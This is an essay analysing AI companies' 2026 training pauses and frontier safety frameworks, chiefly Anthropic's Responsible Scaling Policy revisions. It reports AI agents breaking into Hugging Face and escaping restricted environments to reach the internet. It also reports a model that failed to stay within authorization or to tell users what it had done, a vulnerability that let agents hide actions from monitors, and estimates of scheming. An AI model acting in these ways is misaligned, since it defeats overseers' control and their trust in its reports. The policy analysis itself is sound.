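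In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work. OpenAI first paused work after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down a computing service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its report *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller-scale training continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

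A separate slowdown began on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's frontier safety framework required it to put the right safeguards in place first. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped again. Later that month, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

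| What OpenAI stopped or slowed | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation of research systems, simulated attacks on them and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards |
| Development of GPT-6 Astra | 27 days, from 7 August to release on 3 September | Tighter security, and safeguards against harmful cyber use |
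| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | Repairs to flaws found by agents that tried to break out, and tighter network restrictions |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November |

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It still released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

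The pauses support the critics' main point that release schedules can move. Astra's 27-day pause was almost as long as a 30-day review, and OpenAI still launched the model. Shelving GPT-6.1 put the next Astra release 17 to 47 days behind the October plan, depending on the intended date. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, a gap about four weeks longer than the median time at the top of Epoch's index.

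OpenAI also lost little research when it slowed one model. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the processors assigned to reinforcement learning. In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the number assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the processors and that the total fell by only about 2%. Because researchers moved to other work, the pause was less disruptive for the company, but holding back one model in this way does little to slow the development of others, which may have risks of their own.

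OpenAI wrote that the safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

There is weaker evidence that companies would accept the longer delays that full assurance might need. These stoppages all lasted days or weeks, and most followed an incident or a worrying test result. OpenAI chose the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them. The work was mainly on computer security, and none of it settled how much risk is acceptable. It also did not prevent the September incident, which came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run.

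In October, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards in use, but Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

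### Training and releases since October

Since resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that agents in OpenAI's break-out tests had escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic also began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet in October.

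The industry as a whole has kept releasing models. By mid-November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the scores at the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra as 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for the new Astra and 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI was still among the leaders after skipping a release, but this is weak evidence of how far a much longer wait would set it back while competitors kept releasing models.

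On 18 November, the day after that launch, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before it goes to customers. The company said that safety cases and its demand for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training "slow the pace of model releases" but give it more confidence to proceed. Its public statement that safety work had slowed releases, at least to some extent, is hard to reconcile with the claim that models are released too quickly for such work to be done.

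In its September guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It attributed this difficulty to the complexity that emerges at each new level of AI capability. A longer gap between releases would not remove the difficulty unless researchers used the time to understand their models better.

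## The reply that no company can meet a high bar alone

A developer that waits for better evidence may lose ground to rivals that do not. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this as its main reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropping an implied promise to pause whenever it could not keep the risk from its own models acceptably low.

Anthropic argues that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one company pauses development to build safeguards while the rest continue, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The world might be less safe than if it had continued. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

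Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has a clear lead with such a model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will hold back until it can too. A single careless rival close behind would release it from both promises. If all developers adopted this rule, each would follow the others, so they might all meet the bar or all ignore it.

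Karnofsky (2026), who had joined Anthropic full-time the year before and led the rewrite, defended the change in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He was responding to people who worry about catastrophic AI risk and wanted the company to bind itself, not to safety engineers. Anthropic speaks of a "collective action problem", but Karnofsky does not see the race as a problem of coordination. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by going ahead, but both would be better off if both held back. He thinks this model does not fit because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, those companies would not agree to slow down together, and only an outside authority could hold them back.

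### The grey zone and the pressure on staff

Karnofsky doubts that a company could alarm governments into restraining everyone else by stopping alone. His reason is the "grey zone", his term for a long period in which a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer argue well enough that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after much work, including a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that stopped at such a point would look deluded, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

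Under safety assurance, a plant in the grey zone does not run. The operator must first show that the risk is low, even if nobody has proved the plant dangerous. Karnofsky's difficulty with this rule is political, because he thinks that he and other early supporters of scaling policies overestimated policymakers' appetite for an "assume AI is dangerous until proven safe" attitude. That may explain why one company pausing alone would persuade nobody, but it does not answer the critics' complaint, since a company in the grey zone has by definition not shown that its models are safe enough.

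Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have forced a pause or slowdown, which Karnofsky thought would badly damage Anthropic and do the public little good. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. He expects the new Risk Reports to be more honest because no conclusion in them automatically triggers a pause.

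In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers Williams and Freund (2026) find the same incentive in the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used an escape clause that let it lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, but then it would have been tempted to claim that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Williams and Freund prefer Anthropic's decision to drop the promise and explain why.

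Karnofsky's account is unusually direct evidence for the critics' claim that developers should not judge their own models. Anthropic relieved the pressure by removing the consequence of a bad result. Older industries face the same pressure, but they usually keep the consequence and have someone else make the judgement. IEC 61508, for example, requires an independent assessor.

### Goals that a company can reach

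Karnofsky also complains that the old policy derived its goals from an abstract view of what would make the risk low. People inside Anthropic generally understood it to require protecting model weights against state-backed hackers once models reached a level of capability that the company's leaders thought might be reached within two years. He saw no plausible way to do this in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models heavily enough to have a similar effect. Staff could only try measures that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope that the deadline would not arrive.

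He thinks a safety goal motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner gets a better time by chasing a personal record than a world record. Some evidence supports this. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined, and had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company, by its own assessment, reached the goal on 6 October with an automated system that it compared against almost five months of bounty results.

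Reaching such a goal does not show how much risk is left. The example tank needed a trip that reduced the risk by a factor of 2,000, because engineers had started from a tolerable rate of one burst in 10,000 years. If they had instead based the goal on what they could build, they might have accepted the example design, which reduces the risk by a factor of 295. They would have met their goal, but the tank would exceed its design pressure about once in 1,500 years, nearly seven times too often.

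The same doubt applies to the protection against jailbreaks that Karnofsky counts as a partial success of the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that about ten hours of effort would probably defeat the safeguards on any model, which is not much for someone building a biological weapon. He admitted he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question. With an agreed target for how much effort a jailbreak should take, the two men could at least have argued about whether Anthropic had met it.

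### Greenblatt's estimate for very capable AI

Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood Research, had argued in January 2025 that companies were unlikely to meet a high bar if very capable AI came soon. He was addressing fellow AI safety researchers, some of whom acted as though companies would either produce high-assurance safety cases or stop.

He defined such a case as a thorough argument, open to audit, that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He suggested a total chance below 0.25% over the company's lifetime as a possible standard. He was considering systems that would beat top human experts at virtually any intellectual task that a person can do remotely. He put companies' chance of making the case at under 20% if they built and used the first such system within four years.

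Greenblatt's first reason was security. If the model's weights were stolen, people not covered by the safety case could use it. A company would therefore very likely need the highest security level on a scale by the research organisation RAND, a level meant to protect against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. He thought no company was likely to reach it within four years, particularly without severely reducing its productivity.

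He was also worried about scheming, in which a model hides aims of its own. He thought there was about a 15% chance that the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on similar models would all give reassuring results. If they did, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance of scheming to around 3%. The developer would still have to cut the risk by a factor of about 12 to reach 0.25%. On optimistic assumptions, he estimated that AI might add six years' worth of research, but five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need their own safety cases.

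Greenblatt did not expect companies to stop if they failed to meet a high bar, because a pause would have to last many years and would end a company's chances of staying at the frontier. He thought companies would probably carry on even if they believed they were imposing a 5% annual risk of existential catastrophe. He also thought the more responsible ones probably should, because they could use their AI to reduce the danger from others.

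These numbers are one researcher's judgement, and he offered the 0.25% as a rough guess at what would be acceptable under typical moral views. Relaxing the standard to 5% would help less than it seems, because he thought a company would still need the same security. He and the critics both expect developers to lack assurance for their most dangerous systems, but Collman and colleagues would take that as a reason to stop.

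### Marginal risk and a fixed threshold

An operator must meet a fixed risk threshold regardless of what its neighbours do, so the owner of the example tank could not excuse a higher burst rate by pointing to a worse plant next door. Marginal risk analysis, as Anthropic defines it, is the argument that a company's systems add relatively little risk given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If Anthropic finds the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument to proceed, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

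Some invented numbers show what the argument needs. Suppose that a careful developer's models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, that a careless rival's have a 3% chance, and that the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

1 − (0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 4%

If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 3%. Stopping makes the world less safe only if it pushes the rival's risk above 4%, an increase of about a third. This could happen if the rival took over the careful developer's customers and researchers, or if useful safety research ended. Anthropic's policy does not estimate the size of these effects.

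The risks from different companies' models may also overlap. Someone refused help with a weapon by one company can try another, so withdrawing a model that offers no more help than its rivals may change little. This argument is much weaker for a model that might sabotage its own developer, because that risk remains even if a rival's model is equally dangerous. It is also weak for the first company to reach a dangerous level of capability, since no other company is yet imposing that risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new policy allows Anthropic to reach that level first.

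Mowshowitz expects the behaviour of rivals to become a "basically universal excuse to go forward", and adds that "reality does not grade on a curve". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had described a scenario where others went ahead and, in his words, "we're not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". Five companies could each say this while the total risk kept rising. ONR warns its inspectors about this kind of salami slicing. Karnofsky shares GovAI's doubt that a company can judge its rivals' models and safeguards accurately.

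Greenblatt counted risk differently. He wrote that if three people shoot someone at the same moment, each has committed murder, even though the victim would have died without that person's shot. Ideally, he would set a single risk budget of roughly 0.25% for the whole industry, from which a company could work out its own share, so a company that made up a fifth of the industry would get 0.05%. Anthropic's premise that society should care about total risk can therefore support a stricter limit for each company than it would face if it were the only one.

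### Anthropic's delays in 2026

In February, Karnofsky did not believe that a policy like Anthropic's would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

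Amodei called a six-week delay substantial. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that the American companies are usually within a few months of each other and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and 12% to 23% of a lead of six to twelve months. Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model from February to June. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

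Neither delay stopped Anthropic from competing. Eleven days before the November announcement, it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that made no progress for six weeks would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it had the year before.

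Anthropic lost less than six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the delay. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start, and that it had already told investors in its October prospectus of a delay of more than a month. The company has shown it can wait for weeks or a few months, but Karnofsky and Greenblatt were mostly talking about years.

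Much of what the critics ask for, such as a hazard log and a stated level of acceptable risk, would not require such a long wait or any cooperation from rivals. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but they add some inexpensive promises that Anthropic could have made alone. It could have guaranteed minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or required board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level.

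### How other industries bound their competitors

Careful companies in older industries also faced cheaper, less careful rivals, and governments usually solved the problem by applying the same rules to every company. In 1937, an untested liquid medicine killed more than 100 people in the United States. A law passed the next year required every manufacturer to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, so a company that tested its drugs no longer lost sales to one that did not. After the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain likewise required safety cases from every offshore operator in its waters.

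Banking is a closer parallel, because one bank's failure can bring down others and banks compete across borders. In 1988, regulators in the main financial centres agreed in the first Basel Accord on the minimum capital that international banks must hold against losses, partly to stop banks in lenient countries from undercutting those in strict ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites another banking practice, in which supervisors work inside a bank alongside its employees, as a precedent for placing outside evaluators in AI companies.

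After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear utilities partly policed themselves. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. But a government regulator could already shut down any plant. Each utility also wanted the others to be safe, which Karnofsky doubts is true of AI companies.

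Most of these rules followed a disaster, and none of them fully addresses the difficulty with AI. A country can refuse to let a foreign company sell an unsafe drug or model to its citizens, but that doesn't stop a foreign government from building a dangerous model for itself. This is why Amodei's plan ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian states. Still, the older examples show that when a company could not bear the cost alone, this was usually an argument for a common rule rather than a lower standard.

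### The case for regulation

Karnofsky agrees that "We can't leave this up to the companies" and writes that he would be happy for regulators to take this message from the new policy. If governments asked him how to keep the risk low, he would recommend a system inspired by the US drug regulator, in which developers choose how to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's policy adds that outside bodies should decide which developers must make such arguments and whether they are good enough. This is close to the safety case regime that the critics describe.

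Williams and Freund object that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should have been pushing harder for strong rules. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint more sharply, and quotes a reader who argued that developers are partly responsible for the political will they say is missing. Both criticisms date from the spring. In June, OpenAI said democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In the autumn, Amodei called for limits on the pace of AI development, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits.

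One of Amodei's proposals gives a rough measure of how much competition lowers the bar. He wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a more capable one, about four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has promised to wait on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate.

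In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Amodei has since written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

Amodei also has reasons for continuing besides competition with rivals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone who matters. Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes it is possible to build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what competitors do. The benefits would count against stopping even if every rival agreed to stop, and a safety case would have to establish that companies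 can build AI safely, as he believes.

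## The reply that frameworks are first versions

A defender of frontier safety frameworks can admit that the frameworks lack hazard logs and stated levels of acceptable risk, and answer that they are early drafts. On this view, a developer should publish something usable, find out where it fails and revise it. Karnofsky made this argument in his 2024 article for policymakers, calling the companies' commitments "a sort of minimum viable product", a software term for the simplest version of a product that people can try. The strength of the argument depends largely on what developers have done with their frameworks since 2023.

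### The case for starting early

AI companies release early versions of their products, see what goes wrong and improve them, without waiting for a complete analysis. Karnofsky wanted them to develop safety policies in the same way instead of waiting decades for mature risk management. He expected such policies to be poorly justified at first, and warned the people writing them not to confuse this work with risk management in mature industries. He suggested that critics pay less attention to the lack of rigour and more to how often companies revise their policies, and whether they list and eventually resolve important open questions.

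In 2023 Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had included the evaluation group now called METR, made a related argument to people who were unsure how scaling policies would affect regulation. He did not think voluntary policies were a substitute for regulation, because some companies would not adopt them and oversight would be inadequate. But he thought a published policy would give regulators an existing practice to build on and outsiders something specific to criticise. He would have had significant reservations about scaling policies if he had expected them to make regulation harder.

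His prediction has been fairly accurate. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed Anthropic with similar frameworks, and say that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But legislators have not set a level of safety that the frameworks must meet. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that having a policy of this kind is a large part of what the most promising laws require, but that he saw no law close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

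One weakness of the comparison with software is that iteration needs feedback. A software company soon hears from customers when a button does not work. If a developer sets a threshold for catastrophic risk too high, nothing may seem wrong for years, and the first sign of the mistake could be the catastrophe. Engineers face the same problem with rare accidents, so they look for other sources of feedback, such as yearly tests of a pressure trip. A framework is likely to improve fastest where the developer has a similar source.

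### Campos and the word "responsible"

Campos had already heard the argument in 2023, stated as "That's the V1. We'll raise ambition over time". He asked for evidence that any field or industry had done this within five years. The example he could think of was aviation, which took decades and many crashes. He wanted supporters to say so if they were relying on large accidents to drive improvement, or on having plenty of time before AI became dangerous. Karnofsky answered that he endorsed the "V1" view, and that companies often revise their own policies faster than industries revise their standards.

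Campos also objected to the name "responsible scaling". Several experts had told him that models at Anthropic's ASL-3 level might carry a 1% risk of catastrophe. He thought "catastrophic scaling" would be more accurate and that the existing name misled policymakers. Christiano partly agreed. He believed a very good policy could reduce the risk perhaps tenfold, but found it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not "responsible".

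Anthropic's wording gives Campos some support. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Two sentences later, the company says risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". A reader could take the opening as a firm promise, or the later sentence as a warning that the promise might change.

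Habryka says that Anthropic's staff encouraged people to read the company's policy as a firm commitment. In his comment on Karnofsky's essay, he recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who had himself tied up so he couldn't give in to the Sirens. He says they dismissed his warnings that the promised protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it.

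That is one critic's recollection, but Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He always thought of the original policy as a "v1", and would have pushed for a far less ambitious one had he known that people would treat it as a "sacred cow". Mowshowitz writes that people made decisions based on Anthropic's promises and that breaking those promises will make future coordination harder, though he thanks the company for admitting the change in advance.

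### Anthropic's policy from version 1.0 to version 3.4

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, linked specific test results to specific safeguards. Christiano particularly valued this because it let outsiders see what would trigger stronger protection. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) shows how Anthropic moved away from this link.

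Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, moved closer to safety assurance. Anthropic replaced its predefined tests with an "affirmative case", an argument that a model is far enough from each capability threshold. It explained that predefined tests can miss emerging risks, and said that safety case methods had inspired the new procedures. It also introduced internal critique, advice from outside experts, and written reports on capabilities and safeguards.

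Other changes in version 2.0 moved the policy further from established safety assurance. Anthropic dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous one, because the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure. Engineers usually respond to such uncertainty with a larger margin. Anthropic also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly. An assessor might well approve of that change, since more frequent tests don't necessarily produce better evidence.

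Version 2.1, from March 2025, dropped Anthropic's commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic now considered this unnecessarily complex and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This was another step away from assurance, in which engineers set the requirement before they build the system that has to meet it.

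In version 2.2, which followed on 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. It put those protections into force eight days later. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat at this level involves many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on almost any request, is more likely to cause that than theft. Safety engineers also limit the conditions a system must withstand, and this is the right kind of argument for doing so. But when a company narrows a requirement a week before it has to meet it, outsiders can hardly tell whether the analysis improved or the company fitted the requirement to the protections it had. Karnofsky says people inside Anthropic were confused about what the security standard was for, and some thought it should stop even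 skilled employees with authorised access to the model weights.

The largest revision was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), which dropped the company's promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what rivals did. It replaced fixed safeguards for future models with regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which the company says are "not hard commitments". Mowshowitz calls the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

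Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic dropped a less noticed requirement. Its old policy required it to write an affirmative case explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The new policy recommends a "strong argument" of this kind to the whole industry, at a higher threshold. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with its references to cyber operations, without giving a reason there. Cyberattacks by AI agents became a serious problem a few months later. A hazard log would have recorded why Anthropic made the omission, though it might not have prevented it.

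Version 3.0 moved Anthropic's reporting requirements closer to safety assurance. Risk Reports cover the public models and some that only the company's staff use. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier developer gave a structured explanation of its reasons for going ahead. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to disclose more about its risks, but attached fixed consequences to fewer of the company's conclusions.

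Further versions came quickly. In April, version 3.1 defined in more detail when AI is speeding up AI research, which made that threshold easier to check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

### The frameworks of Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In May 2024, Google DeepMind announced a framework that it called "exploratory" and expected to "evolve significantly". In February 2025, the company added recommended security levels, a procedure for approving safety cases before release, and an approach to models that deceive their developers. In September 2025, it added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety case reviews to some large deployments inside the company. Covering more hazards and requiring safety cases before some internal deployments are steps towards assurance, provided that the safety cases are good.

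OpenAI called its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 a "beta" version. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, and promised to release only those rated medium or lower after safeguards. In April 2025, it reduced the scale to "High" and "Critical" and required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it would release a model with High capability. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition was an improvement, because a risk threshold has to refer to a stated event. But OpenAI did not say what probability of such an event it would consider too high.

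The 2025 version also gave five criteria for choosing which risks to track. A risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing technology, and either sudden or irreversible. Explaining how the risks were chosen is closer to hazard analysis than publishing only a list. But requiring risks to be measurable excludes dangers that nobody knows how to measure yet, and Collman and colleagues argue that poor understanding is a reason for more caution.

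The frameworks have diverged on persuasion, for example. OpenAI removed it from its tracked risks in April 2025, saying it would handle persuasion through other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later. The companies may have had different reasons, but if both were working towards a common standard, one would expect their lists to become more alike.

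Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI did converge in how their frameworks treat competitors. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic widened its exception for rivals' behaviour. In 2023, it covered an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic extended it to any developer about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. That April, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Within six months, all three had made their safeguards depend more openly on other companies, moving away from a fixed threshold.

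### What became of the promises

The table lists the main promises that an outsider can check. Several of them were never meant to be permanent.

| Developer | Promise | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Specified test results will trigger stronger safeguards | September 2023 | Replaced by a written argument in October 2024 |
| Anthropic | Define evaluations for the next safety level by the time it develops models at the current one | September 2023 | Dropped in March 2025 |
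| Anthropic | Train or deploy no model capable of catastrophe without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | September 2023 | ASL-3 safeguards in force from May 2025; promise dropped in February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Write an affirmative case once models can do an entry-level researcher's work | By March 2025 | No longer a commitment from February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | February 2026 | Reports in February and August 2026 |
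| Anthropic | Work towards external review of Risk Reports, asking for comments within 30 days | February 2026 | METR reviewed one section of the August report, publishing on 5 November |
| Anthropic | Match its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks by January 2027 | February 2026 | Met in October 2026, by its own assessment |
| Google DeepMind | Put the first framework into practice by early 2025 | May 2024 | Reported in February 2025 that it had used the framework for Gemini 2.0 |
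| Google DeepMind | Aim to cover further risks, possibly including misaligned AI | May 2024 | Added deceptive models in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards | December 2023 | Replaced in April 2025 by a requirement for sufficient safeguards |
| OpenAI | Track the risk from persuasion | December 2023 | Dropped in April 2025 |

Developers have mostly kept their promises to publish, revise and do research. Most of the promises they replaced or dropped either could have stopped a release or fixed a requirement in advance. A plant operator would recognize this pattern. Such requirements are expensive to keep, which is one reason older industries do not leave them to the operator.

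### Karnofsky's test

Developers easily pass one of the two parts of Karnofsky's test, frequent revision. Anthropic reached version 3.4 less than 34 months after version 1.0. If the version numbers are consecutive, that is eight revisions, or about one every four months. The first two editions of IEC 61508 were 12 years apart. OpenAI took 16 months to revise its framework, and Google DeepMind issued two new versions of its own in the same length of time. Large changes have been slower. Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic's version 3.0 in February 2025, and it took a year.

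The record on open questions is weaker. In 2023, Christiano named four things he hoped Anthropic would improve, and they make a useful checklist:

- **Evaluations with a clearer relationship to risk.** Anthropic still cannot specify in detail which results would show that a model has passed a threshold.
- **Outside checks on security.** Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it follows its own procedures, but that review does not judge how safe the outcome is.
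- **Independent oversight of changes to the policy.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the company's board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- **A clearer definition of the safety level above ASL-3.** Williams and Freund note that Anthropic dropped the higher levels without ever having clearly defined them.

Google DeepMind has made more progress on its own list of possible improvements. The first version of its framework mentioned misaligned AI and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as risks it might add, and the company has since added them. It also listed more precise risk modelling, which is closest to what the critics want, but the company appears to have made less progress there. A company can decide to add a hazard after some research, but to estimate how likely that hazard is, it needs data that hardly anyone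 has.

The threshold for automated AI research is the best example of a question that Anthropic kept working on. The company has defined it in several ways:

| Version | A model crosses the threshold when |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | It can fully automate an entry-level researcher's work; a higher threshold covers a dramatic acceleration in scaling |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | It could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
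| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automation plausibly explains |

In version 3.1, Anthropic explains doubling with an example. If improvements in hardware and algorithms normally make training nine times as effective in a year, two years of progress would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9). The rate of progress has doubled if that 81-fold gain comes in a single year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this. The new definition is more precise than earlier ones, but someone still has to estimate how fast AI would have improved without help from AI.

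Anthropic soon had to apply it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish responded by promising a report on where the company stood against its policy. On 9 November, four days after METR's review, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the research threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, it told prospective investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall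 progress. Both statements can be true, because the definition in version 3.1 also counts progress that the company expects.

This episode supports Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to admit bad news once the admission no longer forced a pause, because the company declared the threshold met before any single model had clearly reached it. Twenty days later, it announced the delay to its next training run and, as Eadicicco reported, a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic paused without a fixed promise to do so, but it was left to decide how long to wait and what would count as enough progress in the meantime.

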